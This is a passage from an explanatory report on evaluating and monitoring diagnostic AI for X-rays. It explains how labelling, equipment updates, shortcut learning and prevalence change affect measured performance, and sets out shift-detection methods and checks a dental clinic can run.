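| Micro-CT | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The model made 44 correct detections under either standard. Based on the sensitivities, the dentists had marked about 100 lesions and the micro-CT reader about 134. Sensitivity fell by 11 points because the micro-CT standard included lesions that the dentists hadn't seen on the X-rays. The gap was wider for a model trained on one dentist's markings. Its AUC was 0.81 with that dentist as the reference and roughly 0.61 with micro-CT.

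The exact figures are uncertain because the 370 images show only 37 teeth, each from two sides and at five angles. The lesions were also all early ones, which are the hardest to find. Judged against micro-CT, the consensus-trained model found 17% of lesions in the outer half of the enamel and 47% of the deeper ones. The reference standard should matter less for large cavities, since dentists rarely disagree about those.

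Dentists disagree a lot about early caries. *Enhancement of early proximal caries annotations in radiographs*, which introduced the first version of this dataset, measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three dentists averaged 0.46 with the X-rays alone and 0.64 when they could consult the micro-CT scans. If a clinic replaces one of its readers between two yearly tests, the measured sensitivity could therefore change even if the software performs the same.

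A model's test results also depend on how the images are labelled and how its answers are scored. In a Turkish study in the July 2026 review, models that outlined teeth and fillings scored between 0.34 and 0.71 (out of 1) on different public collections of panoramic X-rays. The review attributes part of that variation to differences in how each collection's makers labelled the images. Frenkel and colleagues counted a lesion as correctly located if a single pixel of the model's outline fell inside it, and the model located 97.0% of lesions by that rule. When they required the outline to match about 90% of the lesion, the figure fell to 52.9%.

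Before a clinic blames distributional shift for a low score, it should ask the software's maker whether early enamel lesions counted, how much overlap made a detection correct, and who diagnosed the test images. It can then score its local results by both the maker's rules and its own. Scoring one local dentist against the others on the same X-rays also helps. If that dentist finds only 60% of the lesions the others marked, a software sensitivity of 55% reflects the difficulty of the X-rays as much as the quality of the model.

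## Rule out equipment, site and labels as the cause of errors

A local test can show that a model makes more errors than its maker reported, but it doesn't show why. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that changes in inputs, prevalence or definitions can all produce a similar fall in performance. A dentist who knows that root caries is becoming more common may attribute the errors to that trend when the cause is a new sensor or a colleague who charts more strictly, and the clinic would then choose the wrong correction.

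There is little dental evidence on this beyond the comparison of Berlin and Lucknow, in which matching brightness and contrast didn't help. The cases below are from mammograms and chest X-rays.

### A software update in breast screening

Researchers in the Grampian region of Scotland ran a commercial AI model on 55,916 past breast-screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. They compared its output with the cancers the screening service had found. The AUC was 0.95, so the model ranked the women well. But at the threshold its maker had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of them for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the service recalled. The maker had calibrated the model on an older machine from the same manufacturer, but had never evaluated it on the machines used in Grampian.

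The maker used some of the local data to choose a higher threshold. The researchers then plotted the recall rate by month and saw a sudden jump on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. The image files record each machine's software version, and each jump coincided with an upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. During the study, the fifth machine had no upgrade and the AI model stayed the same.

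| Monthly recall rate | Machine software 1.7 | Machine software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

Changing disease can't explain this pattern. Cancer would not suddenly become more common among women examined on four different machines on the day of the upgrade. The first human readers of the same images recalled about as many women as before, and their sensitivity and specificity hardly changed. The increase in the model's recalls was also far too large. With a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 88%, the model would recall 30% of women only if more than a fifth of them had cancer, but the service had found cancer in 0.8%.

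The solution was to use a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. On the 45,444 examinations that the maker hadn't used to choose the thresholds, the recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0% and sensitivity fell from 98.3% to 91.4%. The new thresholds corrected the jump, but the model still recalled more than twice as many women as the first human readers did. There were so few cancers after the upgrade that the maker needed 35 extra cases to set the second threshold. A dental clinic should find it easier to collect enough cases, because caries is much more common than breast cancer.

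This was one product in one screening centre, but the problem has come up elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, evaluated Google's mammography model on 115,973 past mammograms from five services in the UK's National Health Service. The team then ran the model at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, and found a distributional shift that required a new threshold, even after the large test on past images.

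Comparing machines is only fair if their patients are similar. Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2022), in *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography*, trained models on mammograms from one manufacturer's machines and tested them on five other sets. Two of these sets came from Portugal and from the same model of machine, but one of them had younger women and an unusually large share of very small masses, and 55% of its masses were benign. It was also available only in a file format with 256 shades of grey. A gap in performance between two sets from the same type of machine can therefore come from the patients or the file format.

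### When the hospital predicts the disease

A model can also learn to use differences between sites as evidence of disease. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists patient positioning and text on the image as examples of such features, and notes that adding more data does not necessarily help.

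Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The team trained one model solely to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was wrong on only 14 of 30,450 test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

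The model identified the hospital partly from the small metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left or right, which often looked different at each hospital. But it didn't need the marker: when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The model may have used differences in exposure settings, image processing or file compression, which a radiologist would hardly notice.

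The odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai (0.52) as at the NIH (0.012). A model that recognizes the hospital can therefore improve its score without using any information about the lungs, as long as the test images come from the same two hospitals. If we pick one test image with pneumonia and one without, there is about a 73% chance that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so ranking by hospital puts them in the correct order. There is another 25% chance that both are from the same hospital, in which case a guess is right half the time. This gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a ranking that used only the hospital.

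A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, where recognizing the site doesn't help. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana.

To check that prevalence was responsible, the team built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

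| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal, the model performed about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. The more unequal the prevalence, the better the model performed at those hospitals and the more its performance dropped in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so each AUC in the last column has a margin of error of about 0.09. Chance could explain the differences between the rows of that column, but not the gap of 0.26 in the first row.

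A model can also learn a shortcut within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a model could tell emergency patients from patients on the wards with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the team noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of machine gave some information about the diagnosis.

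The same could happen in a dental practice that uses an old sensor for emergency visits and a new one for check-ups. A model trained there could learn to associate the old sensor's grainy images with disease. If the practice later moved the old sensor to the children's room, the model would give healthy children higher probabilities of caries, although neither the sensor nor the children's teeth had changed.

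### COVID-19 models and the edges of the X-ray

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined an extreme version of this problem. Many early COVID-19 models were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources could serve as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The team recreated such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, many of them cropped from scientific articles, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They built a second dataset entirely from Spain's Valencia region, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts.

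| Training data | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed sources | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The Valencia model's performance fell even more than the other model's. Its positive and negative images still came from separate collections, made at different times and partly in different hospitals, so using a single region had not removed the problem.

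Heat maps showed that the models often relied on left–right markers, image edges and the position of the shoulders. Heat maps can mislead, so the researchers also tested the models on edited images. Replacing the marker in one COVID-19 image with one from a negative image reduced the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of nearly 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The model still classed the edited image as positive, so it was also using other features, some of which may have been real signs of disease.

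Differing labels could also have explained the loss. Many of the images from articles probably showed visible signs of COVID-19, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The researchers therefore counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of the disease. The loss remained, so they concluded that shortcuts were the better explanation.

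An outside test won't expose every shortcut. The models could recognize a patient's sex at the new hospitals too. If COVID-19 were more common in men at both the original and new hospitals, a model could use sex to improve its score without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend checking what a model relies on as well as how often it is right. A dental clinic can do a simple version of this check by covering the letters and borders on a few dozen X-rays and running the model on them again. If the model's probabilities change a lot even though every tooth is still visible, the clinic should report this to the maker.

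Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) checked several COVID-19 image collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images, which a model could use as shortcuts. It found them in a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcut.

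Signs of treatment can also be a shortcut, the kind that most resembles what may have happened in Lucknow. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that models for collapsed lung performed worse on two public datasets after the researchers left out images with drains. As Zech and colleagues point out, such a model could miss the condition in an emergency patient who has no drain yet. Krois and colleagues suspected that root-canal fillings may be a similar shortcut for periapical lesions. Tests at another hospital or clinic can miss this error if that site treats its patients in the same way.

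The way the maker labelled the training images can also cause errors. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) found that models trained with only one label per X-ray were prone to shortcuts. More detailed marks on the images directed the models to the right areas and improved their results on outside data. A clinic can ask the maker whether its dentists marked each lesion or only recorded that the patient had one.

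### How much of the loss comes from labels

The micro-CT comparison showed that a model's score depends on how people labelled the test images. In tests across public collections of chest X-rays, this effect was hard to separate from the effect of differences in the images.

Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, trained the same type of model separately on each of four chest X-ray collections, then tested each model on all four. The collections came from the NIH, Stanford (CheXpert), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIMIC-CXR) and a Spanish hospital (PadChest). The table gives the average AUC over eight labels, seven for findings such as pneumonia and one for images with no finding.

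| Trained on | NIH test | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test | PadChest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

On every test set, the model trained on the same collection had the best average score. On the CheXpert images, the NIH-trained model scored 0.12 lower than the CheXpert-trained one. Between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the gap was only about 0.04 in either direction. The labels in those two collections were extracted from radiologists' reports with the same software, which suggests that labels matter. But their images also had similar brightness, so we can't tell from this comparison which similarity kept the gap small.

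Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that labels are the main cause of errors. They trained models on four public collections with over 200,000 X-rays and looked at each finding separately. Models for an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung did well almost everywhere, but models for pneumonia or "infiltration", a vague term for hazy areas, performed very unevenly. The researchers would have expected differences between machines to affect all the findings.

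That argument isn't conclusive, because a blurrier image could hide a faint patch of pneumonia but leave an enlarged heart visible. Their evidence from relabelled images is stronger. Other teams had relabelled some of the NIH images, and for positive diagnoses of pneumonia the F1 score between old and new labels was as low as 10%. The images were identical, so equipment can't explain the disagreement. A model that reproduced the old pneumonia labels perfectly would have scored just as badly against the new ones.

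Cohen and colleagues did not calculate what share of the lost accuracy was due to labels. The share probably varies, since DeGrave and colleagues changed their labels and still found the same gap. Cohen and colleagues advise against retraining a model on local labels, because the model may just learn the local clinicians' habits. Pooch and colleagues instead suggest adjusting the model with a small dataset from the machines a hospital will use it with. A clinic can first relabel a sample to check whether its own labels are good enough for this adjustment.

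In an experiment in *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), a doctor displayed chest X-rays on a computer monitor and photographed them with a phone. The patients and diagnoses stayed the same, so only the images could affect the results. Across eight models, the average correlation between predictions and diagnoses, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, fell from 0.570 on the original X-rays to 0.534 on the photographs. Every model got worse, but the loss was fairly small for such a crude change.

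The average performance of the same eight models, trained on Stanford images, did not drop when the team tested them on 420 NIH images. None was significantly worse than the radiologists who read those images. For an enlarged heart, the models' score fell from 0.643 on the Stanford images to 0.517 on the NIH images, but the radiologists' score also fell, from 0.566 to 0.492. The NIH cases may have been harder, but a clinic that saw only the models' scores would have blamed the software. Different radiologists read the two sets, so their scores are an imperfect control.

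More recent studies haven't settled how much of the loss comes from labels. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, tested models across the same four collections as Pooch and colleagues. According to the summary in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), no model design was consistently robust, and the main causes of failure were in the datasets. Rafferty and Rajan also point out that most public collections don't record exposure settings or image processing, which makes technical causes hard to identify afterwards. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) found bias even in large, carefully curated collections. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) compared results on Spanish and NIH images but drew no firm conclusion, because both the labels and the images differed.

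*A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026), a student thesis at Delft University of Technology, offers a way to separate these causes. It first trains a model to tell which of two sites an image came from. If the model does no better than chance, different equipment becomes a less likely explanation. It then compares how often each site uses each label, and tests a diagnostic model trained at each site on images from the other. If only one site labels borderline cases as diseased, we would expect its model to flag too many cases at the other site, and the other site's model to flag too few. In simulations and on X-rays of hip arthritis, differing labels produced lopsided errors that looked different from those caused by prevalence or equipment. The method needs training data from both sites, so makers would have to run it rather than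 clinics.

### Four checks for a dental clinic

A clinic should first look at which measure has changed. If PPV has fallen but sensitivity and specificity have not, lower prevalence is enough to explain it. If sensitivity or specificity has changed too, the following checks can narrow down the cause. (There are also algorithms that try to classify shifts automatically, such as the one in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024).)

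| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare results by machine | Flags change on one machine, but dentists' diagnoses there do not | Equipment |
| | Flags change on all machines | Patients, disease or an update that affected every machine |
| Compare dates with update logs | A jump within days of an update | That update |
| | A gradual change over months or years | Patients or disease |
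| Relabel a sample blind | The loss disappears with the new labels | Labels |
| | The loss remains | Equipment, patients or disease |
| Match patients on age and dental status | The loss disappears | A different mix of patients |
| | The loss remains | Equipment, labels or disease |

The comparison by machine can start with the share of patients flagged, which can be measured without confirmed diagnoses. If the software flags about 17.5% of patients, as in the clinic with 10% prevalence, and each machine has 500 patients, a difference of more than about 5 percentage points between two machines is unlikely to be due to chance. A comparison of sensitivity would be less precise, with a margin of about 14 points if 50 of the 500 patients have caries. Dentists' diagnoses serve as the control, as the human readers did in Grampian. If both the software and the dentists find more caries on one sensor's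 images, that sensor may be the one used for emergency patients.

For a cleaner comparison, the clinic can X-ray the same extracted teeth with both sensors. Any difference between the sensors' results must come from the equipment or its settings, though the test won't show how accurate the software is in patients. If the clinic has kept unprocessed image files, its supplier may be able to run them through both the old and new imaging software.

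The update log should record changes to sensor software, exposure settings, file compression and the threshold. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven settings in breast screening, including machine version and X-ray exposure, and most of them have a dental equivalent. The log should also record the AI model's version, because makers regularly update products already on the market (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). An AI update would normally affect every machine at once, whereas a sensor update affects only the machines that received it. If nobody kept a log, the image files may still contain the software version, which is how the researchers in Grampian found their answer.

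The dates of staff changes also help, because a new dentist may chart more early lesions. In Grampian, the AI's recall rate jumped while the human readers' rate stayed steady. When labels are the cause, we would expect the opposite, with the AI's flag rate staying steady while the dentists' diagnoses jump.

To test whether the charting has changed, the clinic can mix 200 X-rays from before the change with 200 from after it, and ask the same dentists to read them all without seeing the dates, the original diagnoses or the software's output. Suppose the records show caries in 30% of the earlier patients and 42% of the later ones, but the blind readers find it in 36% of both groups. The rise in the records then probably reflects a change in charting rather than in disease, although the comparison has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points and could miss a small real change. The clinic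 should then score the software again using the blind readers' labels. If the new images make lesions look different, even blind readers may label them differently while applying the same standards. Ianatchkova illustrates this problem with radiologists who adapt to a new scanner. Where a dentist later opened the tooth, the findings can help show which labels were right.

For the last check, the clinic pairs each recent patient with an earlier one of about the same age, with similar numbers of missing teeth, fillings, crowns and root-canal fillings. Age is included because it can affect both how images look and which diseases they show, as *From Adults to Children* (2026) explains for chest X-rays. Suppose the software finds 90% of carious teeth without fillings and 65% of those with fillings. If the share of carious teeth without fillings fell from 80% to 35%, overall sensitivity would fall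 from 85% to 74%. Among matched patients, sensitivity would be about the same in both periods, which would show that the software had not become worse at reading either kind of tooth. The clinic would still have a problem, because more of its current patients' carious teeth have fillings, and the software misses caries more often in those teeth.

If performance is still lower among matched patients, and the clinic finds no explanation in the machines, logs or labels, a change in the disease itself becomes the most likely cause. The clinic can then match patients on lesion stage as well. If the difference in performance disappears, the lesions are now at a different stage from those on which the software did well.

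These checks are much less informative when several things change together. If a practice replaces all its sensors in the same month that it starts treating nursing home residents, it will struggle to tell whether new errors come from the sensors or the patients. Keeping one old sensor in use for a few months, for both existing and new patients, would let the practice separate the two effects.

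## Detect a shift before diagnoses are confirmed

Those four checks begin only after someone notices errors, which can take a long time because missed lesions often come to light months later. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a gradually failing model on health data, with an alarm for a drop of more than 5% in PPV. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm went off shortly after the decline began. When they arrived a week late, the alarm lagged by several batches, and when they took months or years, it did not go off before the simulation ended.

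X-rays and the model's outputs are available on the day of the visit, so a clinic or the model's maker can compare a current batch with one from a period when the model worked well. A difference too large to be due to chance means that something has changed, but the predictions may not have become worse. The research on this used chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, so the dental figures below are worked examples.

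The patients from the local test make a good reference batch because dentists have already confirmed how well the model did on them. The clinic should keep that batch fixed. If it instead compares each month with two months earlier, a prevalence that falls by half a point a month will only ever show a one-point drop, even after it has fallen by 12 points over two years. The reference should also cover a whole year, or the extra children seen during school holidays will look like a shift towards younger patients.

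### Patient data and image settings

The easiest way to compare current patients with reference patients is to use data the clinic already records, such as patients' ages, missing teeth and fillings, and the sensors and software versions used. Suppose 20% of 500 reference patients were over 65, compared with 30% of 500 current patients. The margin of error for the difference is about 5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 10-point gap.

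This comparison shows directly which characteristic has changed, but it can't reveal a change in anything the clinic doesn't record. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) point out in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* that image quality and other diseases often go unrecorded. Ages and sensor names also can't show whether caries has become rarer among otherwise similar patients.

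### The model's outputs

The simplest output to monitor is the share of patients the software flags. It is the denominator of the PPV formula:

flagged share = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

In the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, the flagged share falls from 40% to 17.5% when prevalence falls from 40% to 10%. Each percentage-point change in prevalence changes the flagged share by Se + Sp − 1, here 0.75 points. For a model that only guesses, Se + Sp equals 1, so the flagged share stays the same when prevalence changes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* states that, in general, estimating a prevalence shift from a model's outputs requires its confusion matrix (its table of correct and incorrect results) to be invertible. With two categories, this means Se + Sp must not equal 1.

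The flagged share depends on one threshold, but a model's probabilities can also change above or below it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares all of them. Let F(s) be the share of patients in a batch whose output is s or lower. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two batches at any value of s:

D = max |F_reference(s) − F_current(s)|

In the example, 60% of reference patients and 82.5% of current patients have outputs of 0.50 or lower, so D is at least 0.225. If nothing has changed, D exceeds 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) only about 5% of the time, where n and m are the numbers of patients in the two batches. For 2,000 reference patients and 100 current ones, the formula gives a limit of 0.14, so D would be high enough to set off an alarm.

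Researchers call this black-box shift detection because it needs the model's outputs but no access to its inner workings. For a product that reports caries, bone loss and periapical lesions, the clinic would run three tests and apply the Bonferroni correction, dividing the 5% significance threshold by three. If the product shows only boxes, the clinic can only use the flagged share.

### Less disease or more missed disease

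A fall in the flagged share from 40% to 17.5% could mean that caries has become much rarer, but the same fall would occur if prevalence stayed at 40% and sensitivity dropped to about 0.29.

| Per 1,000 patients | Less disease | More missed disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with caries | 100 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 85 | 115 |
| Missed | 15 | 285 |
| False alarms | 90 | 60 |
| Total flagged | 175 | 175 |
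| PPV | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The model's outputs, even the full set of probabilities, aren't enough to distinguish these situations, because missed lesions can get the same low probabilities as healthy teeth. Checking only the flagged patients would be misleading, since PPV is higher in the clinic where the model misses most of the disease.

The unflagged patients differ much more. About 2% have caries in the first situation and 35% in the second. If a dentist reads 50 randomly chosen unflagged X-rays, we would expect about one with caries in the first situation and about 17 in the second. Reading these X-rays takes an afternoon and is the most useful thing a clinic can do after an output alarm.

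Two changes can also cancel each other out. Suppose prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, but most of the new lesions are early ones and sensitivity falls from 85% to 47.5%. The flagged share stays at 17.5%, while the number of missed patients per 1,000 rises from 15 to 105. A steady flagged share is therefore only weak evidence that the model still works.

*TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that stable totals can hide drift in subgroups. For example, if the share of patients flagged rises from 10% to 15% among children and falls from 30% to 25% among an equal number of adults, the overall share stays at 20%. Reporting the groups separately would reveal the changes, but each group would have fewer patients.

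### Image features

The third comparison uses the images themselves. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, that summarizes its appearance. Similar images get similar lists. Comparing the images pixel by pixel would be useless because no two patients' mouths line up.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures whether images from different batches are less alike than images from the same batch. It needs a similarity score for two lists of features, a and b. A common choice is

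k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the lists and σ sets the scale. Identical images score 1, and very different ones score close to 0. The squared MMD is then

MMD² = average k within the reference batch + average k within the current batch − 2 × average k between the batches

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference batch, 0.62 within the current batch and 0.55 between them. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If both batches came from the same kinds of patients and equipment, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

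To judge whether 0.12 is too large to be due to chance, the computer mixes all the images together, divides them at random into two new batches and recalculates MMD², repeating this perhaps 999 times. If four random divisions give a value of at least 0.12, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (1 + 999) = 0.005, well below the usual limit of 0.05. X-rays of the same patient have to stay together when the images are mixed, or the test will give too many false alarms.

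Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. Output tests were better at detecting prevalence shift, and feature tests at detecting covariate shift. In a longer version of the paper, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. With a current batch of 250 mammography examinations, it detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80%. The feature tests detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts on average.

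The best encoders had learned from images without diagnoses. One trained only on everyday photographs did as well as those trained on medical images, and better in some tests, so a dental company could try a feature test without first building an encoder for X-rays. The diagnostic model's own features were less useful, probably because training had focused them on signs of disease.

### Separating prevalence shift from covariate shift

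The two tests respond to different changes, so Roschewitz and colleagues could combine them to identify the kind of shift. Their procedure needs diagnoses for a reference batch but not for the current batch.

1. Run the output test and the feature test, with a correction for running more than one. If neither finds a difference, stop.
2. Estimate the current prevalence from the model's outputs, a calculation that can also be used to correct its predictions.
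3. Draw a new reference batch with that prevalence. If the estimate is 10%, one in ten of its patients should have the disease.
4. Compare image features again. If the difference has disappeared, call it a prevalence shift.
5. If the difference remains, there is a covariate shift. If the outputs differed before step 3 but no longer do, there is a prevalence shift as well.

The team tested this on chest X-rays from Spain, mammograms from the United States and retinal photographs from three countries. They created each shift by selecting images, for example to raise the prevalence of pneumonia from 4% to 20%, and repeated every test 200 times. With 500 current images, or 250 four-image examinations for mammography, the procedure correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and, on average, 87% of covariate shifts. When the prevalence and the proportion of women changed together, it was right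 75% of the time.

These are good results for a method that needs no new diagnoses, but the simulated shifts were quite clean. Step 2 assumes that diseased patients look the same as before. If sensitivity has collapsed from 0.85 to 0.29, the calculation will estimate a prevalence of 10% when the true figure is 40%. If a new sensor caused the collapse, the images should look different at step 4, so the procedure can detect the covariate shift. If the remaining lesions are smaller, the change may affect only a few pixels beside a tooth. A general encoder could easily miss that, and the procedure would then report a prevalence shift.

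A correction for lower prevalence could then cause the model to miss even more early lesions. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for prevalence when the images have changed can badly damage calibration. They add that their procedure can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients. A clinic still needs its metadata and update logs to tell which has changed.

### Tests on retinal photographs

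Koch and colleagues studied how many images a shift detector needs. They used 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients at several hospitals, and trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. To simulate a shift, they filled the current batch with only one kind of patient or image.

Their most successful detector was a second model trained to tell reference images from current ones. If it can do this with images it hasn't seen before, the batches must differ. The table shows how often it detected each of three shifts after training on 1,000 images from each batch.

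| Current batch contains only | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Women | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The detector was set to give false alarms 5% of the time, so the last row is no better than chance. With 30,000 training images, it detected the change in sex 79% of the time. But this shift would have mattered little, because the retinopathy model's sensitivity was 66% for both women and men. (These figures are for disease serious enough to need a referral.)

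The easiest shift to detect had mixed effects. In patients with other eye diseases, sensitivity was higher than in those without (82% compared with 58%), but specificity was slightly lower (96% compared with 98%). Sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, so some changes in the mix of patients could cause harm. How easily a detector finds a shift is therefore a poor guide to how much the shift matters.

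The method is also less practical for a small clinic than it looks from the numbers of images in the table, because the clinic would first need 1,000 current images to train the detector. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the retinopathy model's outputs doesn't require training a detector. It was less sensitive to most shifts, but with 100 images it detected the one involving patients with other eye diseases every time.

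### Chest X-rays through the pandemic

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on a real change in disease. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a model that detects 14 findings. They applied the MMD test to the image features and the model's outputs together, in batches of 500 X-rays, with 30 days between the periods they compared.

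The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's average AUC hardly changed, and Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. The result could also mean that the drift did little damage, but we can't tell from the AUC. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the AUC doesn't show how the model handled the new disease. The team also used software to extract the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have affected that process too.

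They then artificially changed batches of 4,000 X-rays. The combined test could detect a change when X-rays from patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the batch, but X-rays from patients over 65 had to replace 30%. The team could not explain the difference. A detector that works for an influx of children at a dental clinic may therefore not work for an influx of nursing home residents.

Batch size had a large effect. When the researchers added men to batches of 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when the added men made up half the batch. In batches of 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they made up 40%. A large hospital might collect 4,000 X-rays within days, while a small one could need months.

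### Why a detected shift may do no harm

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether alarms correspond to worse predictions. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blur, noise or rotation, and ran two public models on them. With batches of 200 images, the feature test raised an alarm for 97% of the model-alteration pairs, and the output test for 52%. On unaltered images, each test raised an alarm in only one or two of 30 comparisons, so false alarms can't explain those rates.

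In their most informative experiment, they changed the features without changing the model's outputs. The last step in these models combines 1,024 features into weighted sums, one for each finding. For example, if a sum adds two features, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves it unchanged. The team made larger changes of this kind, and the outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places. The feature test gave an alarm in all six trials, while the output test gave none. The alarms were correct, because the features had changed, but no patient would have received a different prediction.

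For a typical alteration by ordinary blur or noise, about 87% of the change in features also had no effect on the five findings the team studied.

They also examined which measurements could predict how much an alteration would worsen the models' predictions. One measure of this was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (1 for disease, 0 for none). The change in the models' average probabilities predicted the rise in the Brier score with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 from assuming the average rise for every alteration. The feature tests did no better than that assumption. For losses in AUC, however, the feature-based MMD gave the best predictions.

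The two models had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 the team had set in advance. Two better models showed the same separation between harmless changes in features and changes in outputs. All the alterations were artificial, though, and none changed how common disease was.

If a feature alarm goes off while outputs stay steady, a dental clinic has reason to check the sensors and update logs. An output alarm is more urgent and calls for reading X-rays, including unflagged ones. Withdrawing the software after every feature alarm would often be unnecessary.

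### False alarms and missed alarms

Large batches can make trivial differences statistically significant. If a maker compares 50,000 reference patients with 50,000 current ones, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit is 0.0086. In the example, a fall in prevalence from 40% to about 39% would be enough to exceed that limit, although PPV would fall by less than one percentage point. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists this excessive sensitivity among the unsolved problems of monitoring, along with the difficulty of linking detected shifts to their consequences. A maker can avoid many pointless alarms by also requiring a minimum change, such as 5 percentage points in the flagged share.

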